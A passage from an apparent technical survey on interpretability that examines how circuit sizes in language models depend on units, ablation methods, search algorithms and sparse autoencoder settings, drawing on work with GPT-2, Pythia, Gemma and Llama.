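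The ranking of two behaviors by circuit size may be more stable than the counts themselves. Conmy and colleagues also studied sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a later year. The hand-found circuit for this behavior has 262 edges, compared with 1,041 for indirect object identification. ACDC found circuits of 68 and 443 edges. The indirect object circuit is larger both times, by factors of about 4 and 6.5. This is weak evidence, because the two ACDC runs used different thresholds and scores, and the count of 262 omits a large group of edges that would have made up more than half of the circuit.

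### Units, positions and replacement values

A circuit's edge count can vary by a large factor depending on which connections are included, even when the heads stay nearly the same. Conmy and colleagues show this with a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The circuit that researchers found by hand in this model has eight heads. It has 464 edges if every connection between these heads is included, but only 37 if it is limited to the connections the researchers thought most important, which leave two of the heads unused.

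The score also depends on whether the test ablates edges or whole heads. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, the circuit of Wang and colleagues scored substantially higher when edges were ablated. It scored lower when ablation covered every token position than when it respected the positions the circuit specifies. With edges and specific positions, which best match what Wang and colleagues proposed, the median score was well over 100 percent. A researcher who had started with that test might have stopped adding heads sooner, or added different ones.

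The value that replaces an ablated signal also matters. Zhang and colleagues tested their circuits using averages (mean ablation), values from a single corrupted prompt (resample ablation), and constants trained to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's (optimal ablation).

| Circuit | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Resample ablation | Optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
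| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

If we require a faithfulness of 0.85, the 26 heads are enough under mean and optimal ablation, but resample ablation would require different or additional heads. The ablation method can also directly change the size of the circuit that a search finds. For the Python model, ACDC with the same threshold kept 98 edges when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts and 177 when it replaced them with zeros.

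*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* shows that two ablation methods can give different circuits that are both correct. Its example is a tiny transformer that computes what fraction of the symbols so far are "x". The model was compiled from a program instead of trained, so its algorithm is known exactly. One edge tells an attention head the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this signal with the one from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge doesn't belong to the circuit. Replacing it with zeros destroys the information, so the edge does belong. The two methods define slightly different tasks. For indirect objects, the circuit under zero ablation must include the components that make GPT-2 expect a name as well as those that pick the name, while under mean ablation over similar sentences it needs only those that pick the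 name.

### Why a reported size is an upper bound

Researchers often call a circuit minimal if removing any single part loses the behavior, but a smaller circuit may still exist. Suppose three heads contribute 3, 2 and −2 to the logit difference, for a full-model score of 3, and a circuit passes if its score is within 0.5 of that. The score is 0 without the first head, 1 without the second and 5 without the third. No head can be removed alone, so the three-head circuit is minimal. But the first head scores 3 by itself, so it is also a minimal circuit. A search that removes one head at a time from the three-head circuit would not find it. Cancellation like this may well occur in GPT-2 Small, which has negative name movers.

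GPT-2 Small has far too many subsets of edges for anyone to try them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) proved that many versions of the circuit discovery problem, including finding a minimum circuit, are intractable for multilayer perceptrons. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Some versions are intractable even to approximate.

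These proofs are about the worst case, so the minimum could still be easy to find in a particular trained network. But nobody has found it for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, so each reported size is an upper bound on the minimum for its own unit, ablation method and required score. The smallest edge circuit that Zhang and colleagues report has 256 edges, and a better search might find a smaller one. A difference between two behaviors' upper bounds could come from the behaviors themselves or from how well the search worked on each.

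### Parts that ablation misses

Ablation can also make a count too small. If either of two parts is enough for a behavior, removing one of them has no effect, and a search may conclude that it does nothing. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which two heads each send a signal, x and y, to a neuron that computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

The result is 1 if either signal is 1, so this is an OR gate. With both signals at 1, ACDC removes the first head because the output stays at 1 without it. It then keeps the second head, which is now necessary, for a count of one. A gradient-based method found neither head. When both signals are 1, the ReLU's input is −1, where a small change has no effect, so both gradients are zero.

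An AND gate, ReLU(x + y − 1), also has two inputs, but removing either changes the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC would keep both. It would therefore count one head for OR and two for AND, although a Boolean circuit can compute each with a single gate.

GPT-2 Small has a less tidy version of this redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads, listed in their table as the eight backup name movers, began to copy the name. Four of these behave much like ordinary name movers even before the ablation, but the others attend to the names differently. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so favors redundancy.

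It isn't obvious whether a measure of complexity should include spares. A count without them describes what the model normally does, while a count that includes them describes how much of the model is available for the behavior. This choice determines whether eight of the 26 heads are counted. Researchers also can't assume they have found all the spares, since some may appear only after an unusual combination of ablations. The sets of heads that broke the completeness test may involve such cases, but Wang and colleagues did not work out what those heads do.

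### Wrong answers and other sentences

A circuit that scores well on average can still differ from the model on particular prompts. Zhang and colleagues checked this on the 884 out of 100,000 prompts that GPT-2 Small gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the four circuits in the table above gave the same answer as the model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts it gets right. On the prompts it gets wrong, they matched its answer only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of the time (15.2 percent for the hand-found circuit) and mostly gave the correct answer instead.

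The model might make most of its errors when the two names have nearly equal scores, so that any small disturbance changes the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with correct answers where the two scores were equally close. The gap remained for every circuit in the table.

They then searched for the missing parts by adding heads at particular token positions to the hand-found circuit. An extension with 63 additions raised agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 percent on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. Randomly chosen extensions of similar structure reached between 17 and 41 percent agreement on errors. Some of the additions carry information about the object being given. When the researchers replaced this information with that from a sentence about a snack, the circuit again gave the right name on 107 of the 137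 errors that the extension had newly reproduced.

Reproducing most of the errors therefore took 89 combinations of a head and a position instead of 26. Someone who wants to know how a model could pick the right name may reasonably ignore the influence of a bone or a snack. But to predict what this model will do with new sentences, we need to include that influence and so use the larger count.

Another check is to change the form of the sentence. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) does this with variants of the task that have the two names in the opposite order, a passive verb, three people, an extra sentence, or labels such as "Person X" instead of names. For each variant, the researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5 percent of the model's edges and tested that circuit on another variant. They counted the test as a failure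 if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

In GPT-2 Small, none of the seven pairs of variants passed in both directions. Six passed in one direction, and the pair of names and labels failed in both. The circuit for names had a faithfulness of 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. The circuit for labels had a faithfulness of 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. The model gets nearly all the prompts of both kinds right, so the failure isn't due to one variant being too hard for it. The two circuits also shared only 30 percent of their combined edges, but the choice of edges is partly noise, since even two circuits from separate halves of the same set of prompts share only 58 percent.

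The circuit size needed to reach a given faithfulness probably also depends on the sentence form. With the same number of edges, the circuit for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave" had a faithfulness of 0.59, and the circuit for sentences that begin "When John and Mary" had 0.85. A researcher who required 0.8 would need more edges with this method for the first form than for the second, although English speakers would call the task the same.

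Rai and colleagues also mixed indirect-object prompts with prompts for a second task, continuing a repeated list of names. A single circuit with 5 percent of the edges had a faithfulness of 0.63 on both tasks. Circuits of the same size for the separate tasks had 0.63 and 0.60 on their own tasks and did much worse on each other's. The same number of edges thus covered one behavior or two about equally well. Many edges in the single-task circuits must contribute little, so the size of a circuit with a fixed share of the edges is a poor measure of how much behavior it covers.

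### Standard procedures

Researchers could remove much of this variation by agreeing on a procedure. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) provides shared tasks and prompts, and evaluates circuits at a range of sizes instead of just one. It also distinguishes finding the parts that help with a task from finding all the parts that affect it, including harmful ones such as the negative name movers. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing a similar series of sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the edges, with separate curves for the model's correct answers and its errors.

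A curve is more informative than a single count. If one behavior has higher faithfulness than another at every size, it needs fewer edges to reach any required score. If the curves cross, the order depends on the required score, which a single count would not show. Hadad and colleagues (ICLR 2026) look for circuits with provable guarantees, so that the evidence for a circuit's quality doesn't come only from a sample of prompts.

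But a curve still depends on the search method, and some methods do worse on certain tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues found that ACDC and EAP came close to Edge Pruning on indirect object identification with one sentence template and on choosing between "he" and "she", but fell well behind on indirect object identification with 30 templates and on the later-year task. If everyone used EAP, the harder tasks would appear to need far more edges than they do, and the ratio between two behaviors' circuit sizes would partly reflect EAP's weakness. Guaranteeing that no part of a circuit can be removed wouldn't solve this, because such a circuit can still be larger than the smallest one possible.

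Even if researchers all measured circuit size in edges, those edges would not be equivalent, because each counts as one whether it carries the result of a long computation or a copy of one token. This matters especially when comparing models, such as standard and adversarially trained GPT-2.

Finally, a standard has to specify an ablation method, which is part of the definition of the task. If everyone replaced activations with averages over similar sentences, their counts would be comparable, but all of them would leave out the components that make GPT-2 expect a name at all. Whether those components belong to the behavior depends on what we want to predict.

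## Subject-verb agreement: counting neurons or counting learned features

For subject-verb agreement, researchers have counted both neurons and learned features, using the same sentences and the same faithfulness formula. In the first counts, neuron circuits were up to 100 times larger than feature circuits. Later work changed which numbers in the network counted as neurons and how the search scored them, and found neuron circuits about as small as feature circuits.

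The task has four versions. In each, the model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb. Every sentence has a counterpart in which one noun changes number, so the other verb form is correct.

| Form | Sentence and correct verb | Partner and correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
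| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

The last two forms are harder because another noun comes between the subject and the verb. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to produce a verb that agrees with "athlete" rather than the plural "managers".

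### A hundred features or 1,500 neurons

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared neurons and features in Pythia-70M. They trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs, and on the residual stream, which is the running total of these outputs. They scored each feature at each token position by how much the model's preference between the verbs would change if the feature took its value from the partner sentence, and kept those with the highest scores. They then did the same with neurons.

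In Pythia, fewer than 100 feature nodes recovered most of the behavior, while recovering half of it took around 1,500 neurons. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) added the larger Gemma-2-2B in the conference version of the paper, where the counts were about 500 features and 50,000 neurons. Ablating a few feature nodes was enough to eliminate the behavior, compared with hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

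Marks and colleagues concluded that feature circuits are more concise and easier to interpret than neuron circuits. This fit a common view of neurons at the time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders for circuit analysis in 2024, arguing that an interpretable feature usually combines an extremely large number of neurons, so tracing it through neurons can make a circuit intractably large.

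The comparison favored features in one respect, because an SAE's error term could enter the circuit as a single node. In Pythia-70M, these errors made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations. An error node contains as many numbers as the activations, so Marks and colleagues warned that it can't be fairly compared to a neuron. They also tested feature circuits without error nodes and found that removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model.

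### Which numbers count as neurons

A footnote in the conference version defines a neuron as any single coordinate of the model's activations, whether or not a nonlinear function comes just before it. This is broader than the usual meaning. People normally use "neurons" for the entries of an MLP's hidden activations, which are computed with a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A matrix called the down-projection then mixes these entries into a shorter list, the MLP's output. Marks and colleagues counted coordinates of the outputs and the residual stream, not hidden activations.

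Arora and colleagues tested whether this mattered in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the four forms, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. With the same scoring method, circuits made of hidden activations needed about 100 times fewer nodes than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, even though each layer has more hidden activations to choose from (14,336) than output coordinates (4,096).

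Their explanation is that the hidden activations form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture gives the individual coordinates a special role. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains why the residual stream should lack one. Every part of the model reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, so we could rotate the stream's coordinates and adjust those matrices to compensate without changing the function the model computes. A feature that lay along one coordinate before the rotation would generally be spread over many afterward. In a stream with d coordinates, it would contribute about 1/√d of its magnitude to each, or 1/64 if d is 4,096.

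The same trick fails for hidden activations because of the nonlinear function. If two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU sets the negative one to zero, giving (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so these coordinates are not interchangeable with rotated ones.

Suppose a single neuron encodes that the subject is plural, and the down-projection spreads its effect evenly over 4,096 output coordinates. A circuit of hidden activations needs one node to keep this effect, while a circuit of output coordinates needs 2,048 nodes to keep half of it. The actual ratio was closer to 100, presumably because the effects are uneven and many neurons share the same output coordinates.

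Rotating the residual stream would therefore change a count of its coordinates without changing what the model does, so the count is a poor measure of complexity. In practice the coordinates aren't entirely arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues found that some of them regularly take extreme values, and tentatively attribute this to Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, because it treats each coordinate separately. But when they trained models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, the extreme values disappeared from the stream and performance was essentially the same.

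### How the search scores them

Even with hidden activations, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing the scoring method. Both groups had used integrated gradients, the averaging method that EAP-IG also relies on. It estimates the effect of a node v as

score(v) = (v_original − v_partner) × average slope

where the slope is the change in the verb preference per unit change in v. Averaging helps when an effect levels off. Suppose v is 0 in the partner and 2 in the original, and the preference rises one for one with v until v reaches 1, then stays flat. The slope at v = 2 is zero, which suggests that the node has no effect. The average slope is 0.5, which gives the correct effect of 1.

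Integrated gradients needs several backward passes through the model (ten in these experiments), and Arora and colleagues cite earlier work that found it noisy in deep networks. Their alternative was relevance patching, which needs only one backward pass and is described in *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025). Relevance patching replaces the slope with a coefficient from a simplified version of the model, in which some quantities stay fixed at their values for the current sentence. These include the attention weights and the divisors that keep activations at a standard scale.

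RelP treats the activation function similarly. Llama's neurons use SiLU, which multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = −1.28, σ(x) is about 0.22 and the output is about −0.28. The slope there is about zero, so multiplying the input by the slope would give a contribution of about zero. RelP holds σ(x) fixed at 0.22 and multiplies it by −1.28, which recovers the whole output.

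Llama's MLPs also multiply pairs of numbers, and multiplying each number by its slope counts the product twice. For 3 × 4 = 12, this gives 12 for each number, a total of 24. RelP halves each number's share to 6, so the total is 12.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared estimated effects of MLP outputs with the effects of actually replacing them, using indirect object identification in GPT-2 Large. The correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for a method that uses the slope at one point. But the one-point method matched RelP when Arora and colleagues scored connections between attention heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1 on a benchmark of five tasks, where both methods had an average error of 0.08.

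About 200 neurons chosen with RelP gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, matching features from SAEs trained on the MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues used the simplified model only to choose the neurons and tested the circuits in the original model, so the simplification can't have inflated these scores.

| Model | Units | Approximate count | Behavior recovered |
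|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | SAE features and error nodes | 100 | More than half |
| Pythia-70M | Coordinates of outputs and residual stream | 1,500 | Half |
| Gemma-2-2B | SAE features and error nodes | 500 | More than half |
| Gemma-2-2B | Coordinates of outputs and residual stream | 50,000 | Half |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hidden activations of MLPs, scored with RelP | 200 | Nearly all |

### What closed the gap

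The last row of the table comes from a different model, so it doesn't by itself show that the earlier gap was an artifact. But Arora and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B, where the gap had been largest. Circuits of hidden activations again needed about 100 times fewer nodes than circuits of MLP outputs, and were close in size to circuits of SAE features. Using SAEs with 65,000 features instead of 16,000 did not significantly change the size of the feature circuits. In Llama, hidden activations also kept their advantage over MLP outputs when the search used no partner sentences, and when neurons were ablated by setting them to zero.

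Better scoring alone did not close the gap between neurons and features. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied RelP to Pythia-70M, using the original SAEs and three of the four forms of the task. They still needed about 100 features to recover most of the behavior and roughly 1,500 neurons to recover half. They followed the earlier setup, so their neurons were presumably output coordinates too. In Llama, changing the units accounted for most of the difference, and changing the scoring method accounted for the rest.

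Part of the gap in Pythia may be real. Arora and colleagues did not repeat their test on it, and they suggest that newer MLP designs, which multiply pairs of numbers as Llama's do, may let a network store more features while keeping its neurons sparse. Pythia has the older design, so its hidden activations might also need larger circuits than its SAE features.

The figure of 200 also omits the attention heads' part of the computation. Arora and colleagues tested a circuit of MLP neurons by ablating the other MLP neurons and letting the attention heads run as usual. The heads move information between words, so they must help carry the grammatical number of "secretaries" to the end of the sentence. The count can also include the same neuron more than once, as a separate node at each position. Among the highest-scoring nodes for "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 19 appears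 at three positions.

None of these changes made verb agreement a simpler behavior. Judged by the size of its neuron circuit, verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B would have seemed very complex on the earlier evidence and fairly simple on the later evidence, even though the weights and the kinds of sentences were the same. A change of units could still be harmless if it scaled every behavior's count by the same factor. We can't tell from these results whether it does, because the counts are averages over the forms of a single task.

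### Features may still be easier to read

SAE features could be a better unit than neurons even if a circuit needs just as many of them. In a study by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. A circuit of 86 nodes for agreement across a relative clause was small enough to study by hand. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the boundaries of the clause, and others promote the matching verb form. However, the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, so this account covers about a fifth of the behavior.

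Marks and colleagues also used readable features to reduce a classifier's gender bias. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely on gender. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and ablated those, which raised accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9 to 88.5 percent. They abandoned the same experiment with neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Ablating the 55 neurons that most influenced gender predictions, which they could identify only by using the balanced set, gave an accuracy of 75.5 percent.

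These neurons were again coordinates in the broad sense, so the arbitrary basis may be part of why they are hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues could interpret some hidden activations in Llama, such as a neuron that responds to plural nouns in several languages. They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted those 23 into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

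A comparison from Anthropic seems to contradict the result on circuit size. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that transcoders substantially outperformed neurons on reconstruction error, sparsity and automated ratings of interpretability. To get a sparse set of neurons, they set to zero every neuron whose activation was below a threshold, and repeated this for a range of thresholds.

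Both results can be correct because the two groups selected neurons differently. A threshold keeps neurons that are strongly active, while RelP keeps neurons that affect the chosen output. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 5 but no effect on the choice of verb, and another has an activation of 0.5 and adds 2 to the logit difference. A threshold of 1 keeps only the first, and RelP keeps only the second.

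The neurons also served different purposes. Ameisen and colleagues wanted a replacement for the MLPs that works on varied text, so a neuron that was irrelevant to one sentence could be essential to the next. A circuit for verb agreement only has to preserve the difference between two logits on sentences with a fixed structure, while mean ablation sets everything else to its average activity. A few hundred neurons may be enough for this task, even if reproducing the MLPs in general takes far more neurons than transcoder features.

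Ameisen and colleagues write that their tracing method can produce useful insights with MLP neurons in place of transcoder features. But Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues don't report how well the method works when neurons are selected using gradients instead of a threshold.

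## Active features in sparse autoencoders: how the dictionary sets the count

Researchers choose the nodes of a feature circuit from the features that are active on their test sentences, so the circuit's size depends partly on how many features the SAE activates. Whoever trains the SAE largely sets that number through k or the penalty weight λ. A top-k SAE activates as many features for a comma as for the last word of a difficult proof. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* lists this among the method's limitations and suggests fixing only the average number per token. In a later variant, BatchTopK, the trainer still chooses the average, but the SAE keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch of tokens, so one token may have 30 active features and another 100.

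In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that there is a correct L0 for an SAE, and that an SAE trained at any other value learns the wrong features. Other papers on SAEs usually treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, with no correct value. If there is no correct value, L0 is only a setting and does not measure the complexity of what the model represents.

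### A toy model with a known L0

To test this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made artificial activations from 50 known features, whose directions are all at right angles to each other. Each activation is the sum of its active features, and on average there are 11. Some features tend to occur together and others tend to exclude each other, as concepts do in real text. The researchers then trained SAEs on these activations with L0 set to 5, 11 and 18.

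With 11 active features per input, the SAE learned exactly the 50 true features. With 5, every entry in its dictionary was a blend of several true features, and the entries for the most common features were especially bad. With 18, many entries were correct, but others were blends. Setting the count too low therefore did more damage than setting it too high.

At low L0, SAEs learn blends because blends reduce the reconstruction error that training minimizes. Suppose there are two true features, A and B, both of size 1. Half of the inputs contain only A, the other half contain both, and the SAE may use one feature per input. A correct dictionary, with one entry for A and one for B, reconstructs the A-only inputs perfectly but leaves out A or B when both are present, so its average squared error is 0.5. A dictionary with one entry for A and another for "A and B together" makes no error. Likewise,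 in the toy model with 50 features, at an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a lower error than a dictionary of the true features (2.73 versus 4.88).

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for a simplified SAE that if some inputs have more active features than the SAE is allowed to use, small changes away from the correct dictionary reduce the error. Training therefore moves away from the correct dictionary. Researchers usually compare SAEs by their error at a given L0, and at low L0 this comparison would favor the wrong dictionary.

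Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so finding the right L0 requires a test that uses only the trained SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how similar the dictionary's directions are to one another by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of entries. If many entries contain a little of the same common feature, they all point slightly the same way. For example, two otherwise unrelated entries that each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature have a cosine similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. In the toy model, the average similarity is lowest at the true L0 of 11. For a real model, they train SAEs at different L0 values and look for the lowest average, or for the point just before it rises sharply at low L0.

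For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this gives an L0 of about 200 to 250. In a separate test, classifiers that use only a few SAE features to recognize properties of a text also work best near this range, which supports the estimate. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so if the estimate is right, their features are probably blends.

The test is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one, because some of the curves have a long, nearly flat bottom. There may be no single best value, since at an L0 of 750 the Gemma SAE showed signs of being too dense for some features and too sparse for others.

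One result suggests that the data can largely determine L0. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, and in the toy model their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalties, so the trainer's choice of λ mattered much less. But the right L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary, which the trainer chooses. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAE only 25 entries for the 50 true features, the right L0 fell to 7.6, although the inputs still had 11 active features. The 7.6 is the average number of active features among the 25 most common.

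### Larger dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with the same sparsity penalty but different dictionary sizes. Five of them show the pattern:

| Dictionary size | L0 | Copying error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
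| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

As the dictionary grows 32-fold from 3,072 entries, L0 stays between 42 and 44. This stability doesn't show that the count reflects a fact about GPT-2, because the features being counted keep changing and L0 seems to stay level because two effects roughly cancel.

Leask and colleagues separated these effects by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. For each feature in the larger SAE, they found the most similar direction in the smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, adding the feature usually reduced the smaller SAE's error, so it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. For example, the SAE with 1,536 entries has a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 entries has nothing similar. Of the 1,536 features, 657 were new in this sense, and adding them all reduced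 the smaller SAE's error by almost 10 percent. It also raised L0 because more features could activate.

The other features overlapped with ones the smaller SAE already had, so Leask and colleagues swapped them in as replacements. This lowered L0 on average, because the larger SAE used fewer active features to represent similar information. An SAE can do this by combining features. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries needs two active features for a blue square, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have an entry for every combination, so a blue square needs only one active feature. The sparsity penalty favors the second dictionary, although it contains no new information. If the model also represents three sizes, a dictionary with nine entries needs three active features, while one with 27 entries needs only one. The limit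 of this process is the infinitely wide dictionary in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, where L0 is 1 and the features explain nothing.

A larger dictionary can also divide a general feature into specific ones, which is known as feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. If each token activates only one of the three, L0 doesn't change. But a circuit that handles all kinds of base64 text would need three nodes instead of one.

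Feature absorption can lower the active feature count while increasing circuit size. Suppose an SAE has a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the SAE can encode the first letter in the "lion" feature and leave the general feature off. This reduces the count for that token from two to one, although the model still represents the same things. A circuit for a spelling task would then need the general feature plus a separate node for each word feature that has absorbed it.

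Leask and colleagues tested whether the features of a large SAE are combinations of simpler parts by training a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. This meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and represented each of the 49,152 original features using four entries on average. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check these breakdowns, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features the parts belonged to. It was right 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

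If each active feature stands for about four simpler ones, the 42 active on a typical token could also be counted as up to about 170, depending on how many of the simpler ones overlap. Neither count is clearly right. The meta-SAE explains only 55 percent of the variation in the directions of the original features, so its entries don't fully account for those features.

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its units can be divided further. Their small dictionaries are incomplete, and many entries in the large ones aren't atomic. They advise researchers to choose whatever dictionary size suits the task, which is sensible for finding useful features but doesn't provide the fixed unit that a measure of complexity needs.

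### Different random seeds

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for those weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other, and counted the pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 entries, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. Even across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

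Agreement depends on the training setup. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and higher values of k, and more with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs, which probably helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who used a penalty, found a close match for 94 percent of features between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied what the unshared features do in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. Features reappeared about 75 percent of the time on average, but most did so either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments. Removing them did little harm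 to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

The unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often describe the same region with different sets of directions. As with the rotated coordinates of the residual stream, the same signal may therefore need one active feature in one run and several in another.

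Two top-k SAEs with the same k will always have the same L0, even if they share no features, so matching L0 values are not evidence that L0 describes the model. The count for a particular behavior could differ between seeds, though probably by less than a 30 percent feature overlap suggests, because the stable features carry most of the information that affects predictions. Recounting one circuit with SAEs from several seeds would settle this.

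### Weighting features by how much they are used

An obvious problem with counting active features is that a barely used feature counts as much as one that is active all the time. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, weight features by use instead. They add up each feature's coefficients over a large sample of inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives the feature's share p. The effective number of features is then

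F = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The sum in this formula is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, F is about 2.6. Unlike L0, which describes how many features a layer uses at once, F covers the whole sample.

In one MLP of Pythia-70M, 21,000 SAE features were active at some point, but the effective number, F, was 5,600 (a figure caption in the same paper gives 10,000). To test whether F depends on dictionary size, Bereska and colleagues trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on several small parity tasks and applied SAEs with 32 to 1,024 entries. As the dictionary grew, F leveled off when the penalty was strong enough but kept rising when it was weak, presumably because the SAE went on splitting features. Because F still depends on the training settings, they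 recommend using it only to compare networks under identical settings.

Their evidence that F tracks complexity comes partly from grokking. In a small network trained on addition modulo 53, F dropped sharply just as the network began to generalize. Over training, F also had a correlation of 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, which measures how freely the weights can change. The formula for F includes neither accuracy nor the weights' freedom to change, so this link is an empirical finding, and F could have stayed level or risen.

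Bereska and colleagues also measured transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence, some compiled from a program and others trained from scratch. Both kinds had an F of about 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting. This agreement is encouraging, given the networks' different origins. The lower count for sorting is harder to interpret, because most programmers would call sorting the harder task. Either F measures something other than the difficulty of the algorithm, or sorting is easier for these networks than for people.

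Weighting features by use also makes it harder to study goals that a model rarely acts on. A feature that receives one millionth of the total activation would add only about 0.03 to an effective count of 5,600, so the features behind such a goal would hardly affect F, however complex the goal was. Restricting the sample to situations where the model acts on the goal would help, but that requires already knowing which situations those are.

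### Letting the text set the number

In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) vary the number of active features from one text to another. GPT-4.1-mini first rated the complexity of 250,000 passages from 0 to 10, considering vocabulary, syntax, density of concepts and similar qualities. The researchers then fitted a linear probe, which predicts this rating from a weighted sum of the language model's activations at the last token of the passage. The predicted rating c determines how many features the SAE may use. With their settings, the rule works out to

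k = 20 + 300 / (1 + e^(−0.6(c − 5)))

The rule gives more features to passages with higher predicted ratings. A passage with a predicted rating of 3.18 gets 95 features, and one with 9.19 gets 298. In Yao and colleagues' plots, the number of features also rises almost linearly with the rating from GPT-4.1-mini. Because the rule sets the number of features from the predicted rating, this rise mainly shows that the probe predicts GPT-4.1-mini's ratings well, though Yao and colleagues treat it as confirmation that complex texts activate more features.

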